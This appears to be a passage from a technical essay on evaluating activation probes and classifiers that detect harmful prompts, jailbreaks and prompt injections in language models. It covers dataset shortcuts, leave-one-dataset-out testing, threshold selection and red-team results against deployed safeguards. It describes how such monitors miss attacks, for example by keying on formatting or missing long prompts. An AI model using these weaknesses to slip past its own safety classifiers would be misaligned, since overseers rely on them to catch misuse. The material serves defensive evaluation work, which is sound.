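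The same thing happened with CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text revealed sentences with wrong labels, but a logistic regression probe revealed similar errors. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The SAE feature did much better than the probe on the sentences with disputed labels, but both had about the same overall accuracy against the models' judgements, so the feature must have done worse on the remaining sentences.

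Descriptions of features can also mislead. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In the living-room task, a language model ranked the eight leading features by how relevant their descriptions sounded. It put a feature described as laboratory equipment last, yet that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French prompts. A team that selected features by description alone would have wrongly rejected both.

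Finding and removing a spurious cue doesn't necessarily improve the classifier. Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting feature and retrained, which made no difference on the "human" test set and lowered performance on most of the synthetic ones. Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, and the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated. Kantamneni and colleagues took three probes that had done badly under distribution shift and pruned the features that sounded least relevant. Two improved, by 0.024 and 0.052 AUC, but these gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

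Marks thinks experiments of this last kind, in which people use their understanding of features to keep or reject them, are the fair test of whether readability helps. He expects the greatest benefit where a team knows about a spurious cue but can't collect examples that separate it from what the team wants to detect. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed gender as a cue from a biography classifier without using gender labels. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the result less impressive.

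A team can use SAE features to check its data even if its classifier isn't built on them. Smith and colleagues point out that faults like the missing questions are in the dataset, so an SAE for one model can help find them before the team trains a probe on another. The team should inspect only its training and validation prompts, and apply any correction to all its data by a fixed rule, such as putting every prompt in the same format.

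## Whether test data from the same sources is enough

A sealed test set would not have revealed the missing question marks that Smith and colleagues found in their harmful prompts. A random split puts the same pattern into the training and test prompts, so a probe that relies on it does well on both. The test score is then a fair estimate of the probe's performance on more prompts from the same collections, but not on users' prompts, which come from elsewhere.

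Test data from the same sources as the training data can overstate performance even without selection bias. A team can choose one probe in advance, try no others, evaluate it only once on the test set, and still report a score far above what the probe will get in use.

### How a probe learns the dataset

Suppose a team takes 1,000 harmful prompts from a contractor and 1,000 harmless ones from an archive of office emails. The contractor wrote one-line commands, while the emails have greetings and signatures. The team trains on 800 of each and tests on the remaining 200 of each. A probe that detects only greetings and signatures gets every test prompt right. In use, it lets through a harmful request written as an email and flags a harmless one-line command such as "Sort this list by date."

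The risk is greatest when every dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, as many public ones are. Anything that identifies the dataset then also predicts the label. In a related failure, Gemini probes trained only on short prompts missed attacks in long ones.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin measured how much this matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. He gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The datasets cover direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary emails, questions and instructions. Two of the password datasets share a system prompt, so he merged them for testing. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six are entirely harmful, five entirely benign and six mixed.

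He trained linear probes and scored them in three ways. The first was fivefold cross-validation on all the datasets mixed together. The second used the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. The third was LODO, in which he trained on all the datasets but one and tested on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, the official test sets 0.997 and LODO 0.912. The share of harmful–benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1 in 250 under cross-validation to 1 in 11 under LODO. The official test sets did not show this increase, because they came from the same sources as the training data.

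The dataset sizes help explain the near-perfect scores. In about 98% of the harmful–benign pairs in Fomin's collection, the two prompts come from different datasets. A classifier that identified each prompt's dataset and used the share of harmful prompts in that dataset as its score would have an AUC of about 0.97, without using anything else about the prompt. Fomin's probes could have come close to this AUC in the same way, since a linear classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 89% of the time from the activations and 97% from SAE features.

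The gap appeared in all four models he tested this way.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(A point is 0.01 AUC. The rounded figures for the last model give 16.9.)

The size of the loss varied greatly between datasets. For the six with official test sets, the accuracy of probes on Llama fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, although the two accuracies compared for each dataset come from different samples of prompts. The losses also differed between models. When InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, was left out of training, probes on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while probes on the smallest Qwen model caught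 none.

Datasets with only one label don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets with both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than under cross-validation. Fomin left out the sixth such dataset, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are harmful.

Some of the loss in the headline AUC may come from pooling scores across probes rather than from worse detection. LODO trains 17 separate probes, and Fomin pools their scores to calculate one AUC. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, some pairs of examples from different datasets end up in the wrong order, even though each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so the probes' scales probably differed. But a difference in scale can't affect the AUC within a single dataset, and the AUC on BIPIA alone was only 0.655, so at least some of the loss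 comes from worse detection.

Fomin, the study's only author, works at Zenity, a security company, and published the study at a workshop. A security vendor has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat the comparison. He has released his code, and the datasets are public.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which SAE features rely on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, then the feature's retention is

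$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 2.2 and 0.5 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.25, so the retention is 0.25. Most of the feature's weight depends on the third dataset. If leaving out a dataset changed the weight's sign, the ratio would be negative.

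Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama were shortcuts (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%. The share at the 0.5 cut-off also rose with the number of features counted, from 25% for the top 20 to 43% for the top 200.

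Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama passed a simpler check because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on benign ones. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single prompt-injection dataset.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Password extraction appears mainly in Mosscap, one of the 18 datasets, so a feature that detects requests for a secret password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though such requests are real attacks. Weights can also shift between near-duplicate features when the training data change, because the penalty redistributes weight among them.

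Fomin also does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier hardly changed the average AUC, although AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

Before training, he also tried to remove information about each example's source dataset from the activations by deleting the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Detection of one set of email attacks improved by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent fell by 34. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. None of the seven remedies he tried, which included reweighting the datasets, raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

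### Nested LODO

Fomin picked the layer and token position by LODO accuracy for all his main models except Llama-3.1-8B. He therefore used the left-out datasets both to choose these settings and to measure the results, so the LODO results for those models are probably somewhat too high. If so, the true gaps are larger than he reports, which would strengthen his conclusion.

In nested LODO, the team makes every choice without the dataset that will provide the score:

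1. Leave out one dataset, A.
2. For each remaining dataset B, train every candidate on all the data except A and B, then score it on B.
3. Pick the candidate with the best average score over all the Bs.
4. Retrain it on everything except A, and score it on A.
5. Repeat with each dataset in the role of A, and average the scores from step 4.

With 17 datasets and seven candidates, this takes 969 training runs. (There are 136 pairs of datasets, and a probe trained without a given pair can be used whichever of the two is A.) That is practical for linear probes, which Fomin says take minutes per run, but not for large classifiers.

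We can work out a rough version from the accuracies Fomin reports on Llama for seven combinations of layer and token position, three of which are shown in the table. LLMail is a set of about 10,000 email attacks.

| Layer and token | All 17 datasets | The 16 without LLMail | LLMail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27, end of user's message | 82.3% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Layer 31, end of user's message | 81.8% | 82.9% | 71.4% |
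| Layer 31, end of whole prompt | 78.9% | 84.1% | 29.1% |

A team that chose by ordinary LODO would pick the first combination and report 82.3% accuracy. If it excluded each test dataset when choosing, it would still pick the first combination for 16 of the 17 datasets. But with LLMail excluded, the third combination scores highest, and it catches only 29.1% of the LLMail attacks. Average accuracy with this method is about 77%, compared with 82.3% under ordinary LODO.

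This estimate is imprecise because true nested LODO would also leave LLMail out when training the probes for the other 16 datasets, and because a single dataset accounts for the entire difference. Still, it shows that a choice based on 105,000 prompts can depend on one of 17 sources.

### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Computer vision researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to train image classifiers that would work on an unseen domain, such as cartoons when the training images are photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen training methods on seven image collections, using 58,000 trained models. Many of the methods were designed for unseen domains. None of the methods beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one point on average.

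They argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, because every such rule assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old ones. They tested three rules:

- Choose on validation images from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on average. This assumes that the new domain is like another draw from the same population of domains.
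- Choose on validation images from the test domain itself. They call this an oracle, don't accept it as a fair test, and ask researchers to label any result that uses it.

With ordinary training, tuning on the test domain (the oracle) gave an accuracy 2.3 points higher than validation on the training domains. This suggests how much a researcher could gain from such tuning, although part of the gain could come from better choices.

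Choosing models by leaving out training domains gave worse results than ordinary validation. In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) report that ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 63.8% when models were chosen by leaving out domains and 67.0% when they were chosen by ordinary validation. Most of the difference comes from one artificial collection of coloured digits, in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Without that collection, the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%.

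A probe team therefore has to leave out whole datasets only in the outer loop. The inner loop can choose candidates on a random validation split of the remaining datasets or by leaving out one more dataset at a time. The final score is fair in both cases, so the team can use whichever selection rule it expects to yield better probes, as long as it chooses the rule beforehand. *Finding Lost Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that how researchers select a model matters at least as much as how they limit its complexity.

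Both versions of nested LODO need several sources of harmful prompts. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) considers a team with so few positive examples that it can't spare any for validation. Such a team would have to choose its settings in advance.

### Training on a single harmful dataset

Many studies of probes have used far fewer sources than Fomin did. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reproduced the usual design by combining one harmful dataset with one benign dataset, taking at most 500 prompts from each. They trained a support vector machine on the last token's activations and tested it on a random 20% of the prompts. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

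They then tested the classifiers on datasets not used in training. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the same benign training set in both rows.

| Harmful training set | Same sources | New benign set (Dolly) | New harmful set (HarmBench) | New harmful set (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

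Across seven models, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the new benign prompts and by 56 to 99 points on the new harmful ones. Changing the layer didn't help much. On Llama, classifiers using the first, middle or last layer detected between 23% and 42% of AdvBench prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length the same. On Llama, the classifiers still flagged 75% to 91% of these harmless prompts. When the language model also reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the share flagged fell to 4% or less. The classifiers had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in these datasets. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the same sources,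 with most accuracies above 95%.

These results measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a lower threshold might recover some of the loss. Training on one harmful dataset is also an extreme case. In Fomin's LODO tests, probes on the same Llama model were trained on many datasets and detected 90.8% of AdvBench. More sources seem to help a lot, though the probes detected only 42.8% of HarmBench.

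A team can also change its training data so that format doesn't predict the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes probes meant to distinguish test prompts from real use, the task that Nguyen and colleagues studied. At every layer examined, a standard probe classified over 94% of real-use prompts in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on paired data, which removed the link between format and label, learned to distinguish the two contexts. A safety team could similarly collect harmful emails and harmless one-line commands to pair with the harmless emails and harmful commands it already has.

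### An instruction that helps on unfamiliar datasets

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), both of Zenity, looked for improvements that would carry over to new datasets. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message, and gave the probe the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user's answer stays the same. They used 13 datasets and three models and scored everything under LODO.

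For each of the nine datasets that contain harmful prompts, David and Fomin calculated an AUC, which measures how well the probe ranked that dataset's harmful prompts above a shared pool of benign prompts. Adding an instruction raised the average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936 on Llama. The average rose by 0.032 on Gemma and by 0.006 on Qwen, where it was already high. AUC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of dataset and model.

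On Llama, asking for a choice between two meaningless labels raised the average AUC by 3.6 points, almost as much as the 3.8 points from labels meaning malicious and benign. An instruction just to read the message carefully had little effect on the average, but it raised the AUC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.88 and lowered it on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63.

David and Fomin compared seven instructions, so choosing the best by its LODO score brings back selection bias. Two instructions asked the model to classify irrelevant properties of the text. The one about grammar raised the average on Llama by 2.0 points, and the one about length lowered it by 1.6. This 3.6-point difference is nearly as large as the reported gain, though there was no obvious reason to expect either instruction to do better. The improvement in 22 of 27 cases is better evidence that asking for a classification helps than that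 any particular wording is best. A team could use nested LODO to choose the wording, just as it would to choose a layer.

### Selection bias compared with distribution shift

Selection bias shrinks as the team collects more prompts, but the performance loss on new sources may not. For probes with a true AUC of 0.90, the table uses the earlier formulas to show how far the best validation AUC would exceed that value.

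| Harmful and benign prompts, each | Best of 20 independent probes | Best of 480 independent probes | Best of 480 probes with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

(The first entry for 480 independent probes is slightly too high, because the AUC can't exceed 1.)

Fomin's cross-validation and LODO scores differed by 0.080 to 0.165. In the table, selection bias reaches that range only with 50 prompts of each kind and hundreds of independent probes. Real probes are usually highly correlated, which reduces the bias, so for a team with a few hundred prompts or more, the change of source is likely to be the larger problem. With tens of thousands of prompts, selection bias is tiny, which is why Fomin's cross-validation and official test sets agreed closely.

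The order can reverse when a team selects features on all its data. In the earlier examples with 100 prompts, picking ten useless features from a large pool inflated the AUC by 0.36 and 0.46, more than any gap in Fomin's study. Selection is therefore the first concern for a team with 100 prompts and a large SAE.

Selection bias and limited source coverage have to be corrected separately. A team that chooses its probe before testing avoids selection bias, but its score still applies only to the sources in the test set. Testing on left-out datasets covers new sources, but the score is too high if the team tries hundreds of probes on them and reports the best.

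That second bias can be large even with many prompts, because the relevant sample size is the number of datasets. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for Llama's AUC under LODO is 0.911 to 0.915, but this covers only the uncertainty from drawing more prompts from the same 17 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across datasets was about 16 points. If we treat the datasets as a random sample of possible sources, the average accuracy has a standard error of about four points. More prompts from existing sources would hardly reduce that error, so a team with money for another 5,000 prompts should probably buy them from several new sources.

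### Is LODO too pessimistic or too lenient?

One objection to LODO is that it makes the task harder than it will be in use. A company that expects password attacks would collect examples of them, but leaving out Mosscap removes nearly all such examples from training. Public datasets also use different definitions of "malicious", so a probe can lose accuracy on a new dataset for a reason that wouldn't matter to a company that applies one definition throughout.

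LODO can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, and their activations are similar, so leaving out only one keeps close relatives of its prompts in training. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out whole categories of attack lowered overall accuracy by a further 2.6 points compared with LODO. (It doesn't always make things worse. Detection of LLMail improved by 9.9 points when he also left out the other hidden-instruction datasets.)

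The language model itself may have been trained on the left-out dataset. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* raises this problem for image models trained on huge web datasets, which may already include the domains meant for testing. Public attack datasets may well be in a language model's training data too. Its activations could then separate those prompts more clearly than they would separate new ones.

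Fomin accepts that LODO understates the loss when datasets were built in similar ways, and that its estimate may be too high or too low when the datasets don't represent real traffic. He recommends choosing datasets with distinct kinds of attack and formatting, and training a classifier to check how easily the datasets can be told apart. He also warns that LODO doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the safety classifier.

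His reply is reasonable, but it means that a LODO score estimates performance on another dataset of the same general kind, not performance in use. A company that can label a random sample of its own traffic can measure false alarms better that way. But harmful requests are rare in most traffic, so the sample would contain few of them, and the company would still need LODO or something like it to estimate how many its classifier misses.

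### Near-duplicates, authors and dates

Even a team with a single source can make its test set more demanding by keeping related prompts together. Suppose it has 2,000 harmful prompts made from 50 jailbreak templates, with 40 variants of each. If a random split puts 20% of the prompts in the test set, each test prompt will have, on average, about 31 variants of the same template in the training set. The probe can then do well by recognising templates. To test it on new templates, the team has to put all the variants of each template in either the training set or the test set.

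The variants also make the test set look larger than it is. If a probe's results on two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its measured detection rate is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5 times as large as it would be for independent prompts. The 2,000 prompts then give about as much information as 98 independent ones.

A team can find such groups by searching for exact copies, ignoring spacing and capitalisation, and then using text similarity to find near-copies. If prompt A closely resembles B, and B closely resembles C, all three belong in one group. The team should form these groups across all its datasets before splitting the data.

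Fomin's search found 10.5% exact duplicates across datasets, all benign. LODO doesn't eliminate this leak, although he says it does, because leaving out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others. He is probably right that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, since the copies make some left-out benign prompts easier to classify. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided a similar leak in their image experiments by giving each domain different handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had made each domain by rotating the same 1,000 digits, so the same digit could appear in both training and testing.

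Grouping prompts by author accounts for testers' personal habits. One tester may begin every attack with a fictional story, and another may always write in lower case. If the training and test sets both contain prompts from the same tester, the probe can use those habits to recognise attacks. With ten testers, the team could train on eight and test on the other two, or rotate through all ten as in LODO.

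Splitting by date comes closest to what happens after release, because a deployed classifier receives only prompts written after its training data. A team could train on prompts collected up to June, choose a probe using prompts from July and August, and test it on prompts from September. A jailbreak that first spread in September would then be new to the probe, whereas a random split would put some examples of it in the training set. One month may be unusual, so the team could repeat the test with earlier cut-off dates. It should also remove September prompts that copy earlier ones, unless it expects users to keep sending the same prompts.

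## Alarm thresholds and rare misuse

A probe can rank prompts well on every dataset left out of training and still produce almost nothing but false alarms once deployed, because harmful prompts usually make up a large share of test sets but are very rare in real traffic.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one exchange (a prompt and the model's response) in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The table shows what happens in a million exchanges.

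| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 999,490 | 999,491 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are correct, so the classifier's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is about 1.8%. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

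The last fraction is 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800, but there are 99,999 benign exchanges for every harmful one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses this relation to show how selective a prediction must be. If 1% of people go on to offend, the true positive rate must be at least 99 times the false positive rate for half the flags to be correct. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the true positive rate must be at least 99,999 times the false positive rate. A classifier that catches 90% of misuse could flag no more than nine of every million benign exchanges.

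Individual scores also need to be corrected for how rare misuse is. If a team calibrates its classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a prompt from that mix is harmful. In traffic with one harmful prompt in 100,000, the same score means odds of about 1 to 1,000.

The AUC gives little warning of any of this. If harmful and benign scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, the classifier in the table has an AUC of about 0.999. Now suppose classifier A scores 1% of harmful exchanges below every benign one, classifier B scores 1% of benign exchanges above every harmful one, and both rank everything else correctly. Both have an AUC of 0.99. At a threshold that flags 0.05% of benign exchanges, A catches 99% of misuse and B catches none. (A metric that weights false alarms heavily, like the one for the Gemini probes, would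 distinguish them.)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect of rarity on a related task, detecting AI agents that have started following an attacker's instructions. In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples, and none varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct alarm.

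Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test set. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks). At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives.

Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Diverting 509 exchanges in a million to a weaker model is a small nuisance, but banning 509 users would be indefensible. A team can also pass the flagged exchanges to a second, better classifier. If it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the benign ones, about 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises to 45%. The gain is smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

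A classifier that checks a response after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the team has to set its threshold on whole exchanges. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines the false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. In practice, the alarms would probably be concentrated, with a virologist getting many and most users getting none.

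### Choosing the threshold is another selection

Suppose a team wants to report its probe's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and its test set has 100 benign prompts and 20 harmful ones. The team can flag only one benign prompt. The two highest benign scores are 0.97 and 0.81, so it sets the threshold just above 0.81. This threshold catches 16 of the harmful prompts, and the team reports a true positive rate of 80%.

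On another 100 benign prompts, the highest scores might be 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.79. The team's threshold would flag three of these prompts. To flag only one, the team would have to raise the threshold to just above 0.90, where it might catch only 13 of the 20 harmful prompts (65%).

On average the reported false positive rate is too low, although the second sample could also have been more favourable than the first. If a new benign prompt is ranked by score with the 100 in the test set, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, and it sets off a false alarm if it takes one of the top two. The actual false positive rate therefore averages 2/101, or about 2%, which is twice the reported rate. For a probe with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.90, the true positive rate at an actual false positive rate of 1% is about 30%, but the team would report about 37% on average.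 With 2,000 benign prompts and a target of 0.05%, the actual false positive rate is also about twice the reported rate.

In this example, only the benign scores determined the threshold. If the harmful examples also influence it, the detection rate at that threshold is biased as well. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), using data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and, in each sample, picked the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (the share of people without depression who test negative).

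In samples of 100 people, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and estimated sensitivity was on average 6.4 percentage points too high, compared with 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Estimated specificity was within a point of its true value at every sample size, probably because there were nine times as many people without depression as with it. When Levis and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 8 instead, the average error in both measures was below one point.

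Choosing among probes by their true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate adds more bias. With 100 harmful test prompts and an actual true positive rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good, independent probes would score about 9 points too high, even if the team knew the correct threshold for each.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used attack data to set the thresholds for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. Of the threshold pairs they tried, they chose the one that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms on benign data below set limits. They then reported that the system blocked 95% of a held-out part of the same dataset. The attempts in that part used techniques absent from the training data, but the description suggests that they may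 have helped to set the thresholds. Two thresholds can't overfit thousands of attempts by much. However, the whole dataset targets the same ten questions, so it contains less independent information than its size suggests.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

A team can avoid this bias by setting the threshold on benign examples outside the test set, as in the earlier sample plan. The false positive rate on the test set will then usually differ from the target, and the team should report the measured rate.

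Even on separate data, matching the observed rate to the target leaves a good chance of exceeding it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in simulations and proposes a safer rule, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out step by step. The team sorts $n$ benign scores from lowest to highest and considers using the $k$-th as the threshold. If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false positive rate, the chance that the true rate exceeds it is

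$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

This follows from comparing the $k$-th score with the ideal threshold, which exactly $\alpha$ of all benign exchanges exceed. The $k$-th score is too low a threshold if at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall below the ideal one, and each score has probability $1-\alpha$ of doing so. The team uses the lowest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most, say, 5%.

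Under this rule, with a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 benign exchanges, the threshold can flag at most four of them. If a team allowed ten, which is exactly 0.1%, it would have a 58% chance of exceeding the limit in use.

Setting the threshold at the highest benign score satisfies the rule only if $(1-\alpha)^n$ is at most 5%, which requires at least 2,995 benign examples for a limit of 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. If there are too few examples for the highest score to guarantee the limit, no other score in the sample can, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out.

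### Exact intervals for rare alarms

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign examples could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.1%, because at that rate it would raise none in 3,000 examples about 5% of the time. In general, zero false alarms in $n$ benign examples means the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

When there is at least one alarm, the exact binomial interval gives a range of plausible alarm rates. If $x$ is the number of alarms, the lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more alarms would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

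| False alarms | Benign examples | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.037% to 0.066% |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.046% to 0.055% |

(The upper end in the first row is 0.12% instead of 0.1% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.)

Comparing two classifiers takes even more data. If their true false-alarm rates are 0.05% and 0.04%, they will raise about 50 and 40 false alarms on 100,000 benign examples. If their false alarms are independent, the difference of 10 is about one standard error. With a million examples, the difference would be about 100, or more than three standard errors.

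A common shortcut for calculating a 95% confidence interval is to take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With zero alarms, this gives an interval of zero width. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of interval for their system's effect on real traffic, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If this means 19 extra refusals, the exact interval is about 0.23% to 0.59%, and the shortcut gives 0.21% to 0.55%. The shortcut is adequate for 19 events but would be poor for two or three.

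One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, so its measured precision was 100%. They also reported that its precision could be as low as 77% at a 2% attack rate, because the exact upper limit on its false positive rate was 0.4%. With the same limit, precision could be as low as about 0.2% if only one session in 100,000 were an attack.

### Resampling by source

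An exact binomial interval assumes that the examples are independent. If 50 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges come from ten users with five alarms each, the number of independent events is closer to ten than to 50. The exact interval for a count of ten runs from 4.8 to 18.4 users, or 24 to 92 alarms, so the interval for the false alarm rate widens from 0.037–0.066% to 0.024–0.092%.

Real clusters differ in size, so teams usually resample instead:

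1. Group the examples by source, such as the user, the author or the template.
2. Draw as many sources as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, and keep all the examples from each source drawn.
3. Recalculate the error rate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Abbasi and colleagues did this 2,000 times with 117 groups of sessions, each built around one user task. In this test, the best detector flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 32%, with an interval from 20% to 59%.

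Resampling fails when there are no alarms, because every resample also has none. A team can instead treat each source as a single example. If 3,000 benign exchanges came from 300 users and none triggered an alarm, the exact bound for 300 examples implies that fewer than about 1% of similar users would have had an alarm over the same number of exchanges. Resampling is also unreliable with only a handful of sources, because they give little information about how different the next source might be.

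### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues made these choices for a deployed system of safeguards at Anthropic. Its final version is a cascade, like the one for Gemini, with a linear probe as the first stage. When an exchange reaches the larger classifier, the system combines the two stages' scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

To compare probes, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people Anthropic pays to look for ways past its safeguards. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. The researchers set each probe's threshold to the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat described earlier, then counted how many attacks still succeeded.

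Cunningham and colleagues also used the same 7,000 exchanges to tune the weights for combining classifiers and to compare sets of layers, training losses and the number of tokens over which the probe averages its scores. Their default probe uses the options that did best in these comparisons: all the layers, a loss that emphasises the most suspicious tokens, and an average over 16 tokens. If they chose the defaults because of these results, the probe's attack success rate of about 1.4% is somewhat too low.

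Each red-teamer wrote many similar exchanges, so the exchanges were not independent. If they had been, the standard error of the reported rate would be 0.14 percentage points, and the best of ten equally good, independent probes would look only about 0.2 points better than it was. If the similarity between exchanges raised the variance tenfold, this bias could reach 0.7 points, half the reported rate. The real bias is probably smaller, because similar probes make similar mistakes.

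Cunningham and colleagues then ran a fresh test of the whole design by having people attack the finished system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The table shows their results for four systems and adds exact intervals, which assume that attempts are independent.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Exact 95% interval | Refusals in production |
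|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
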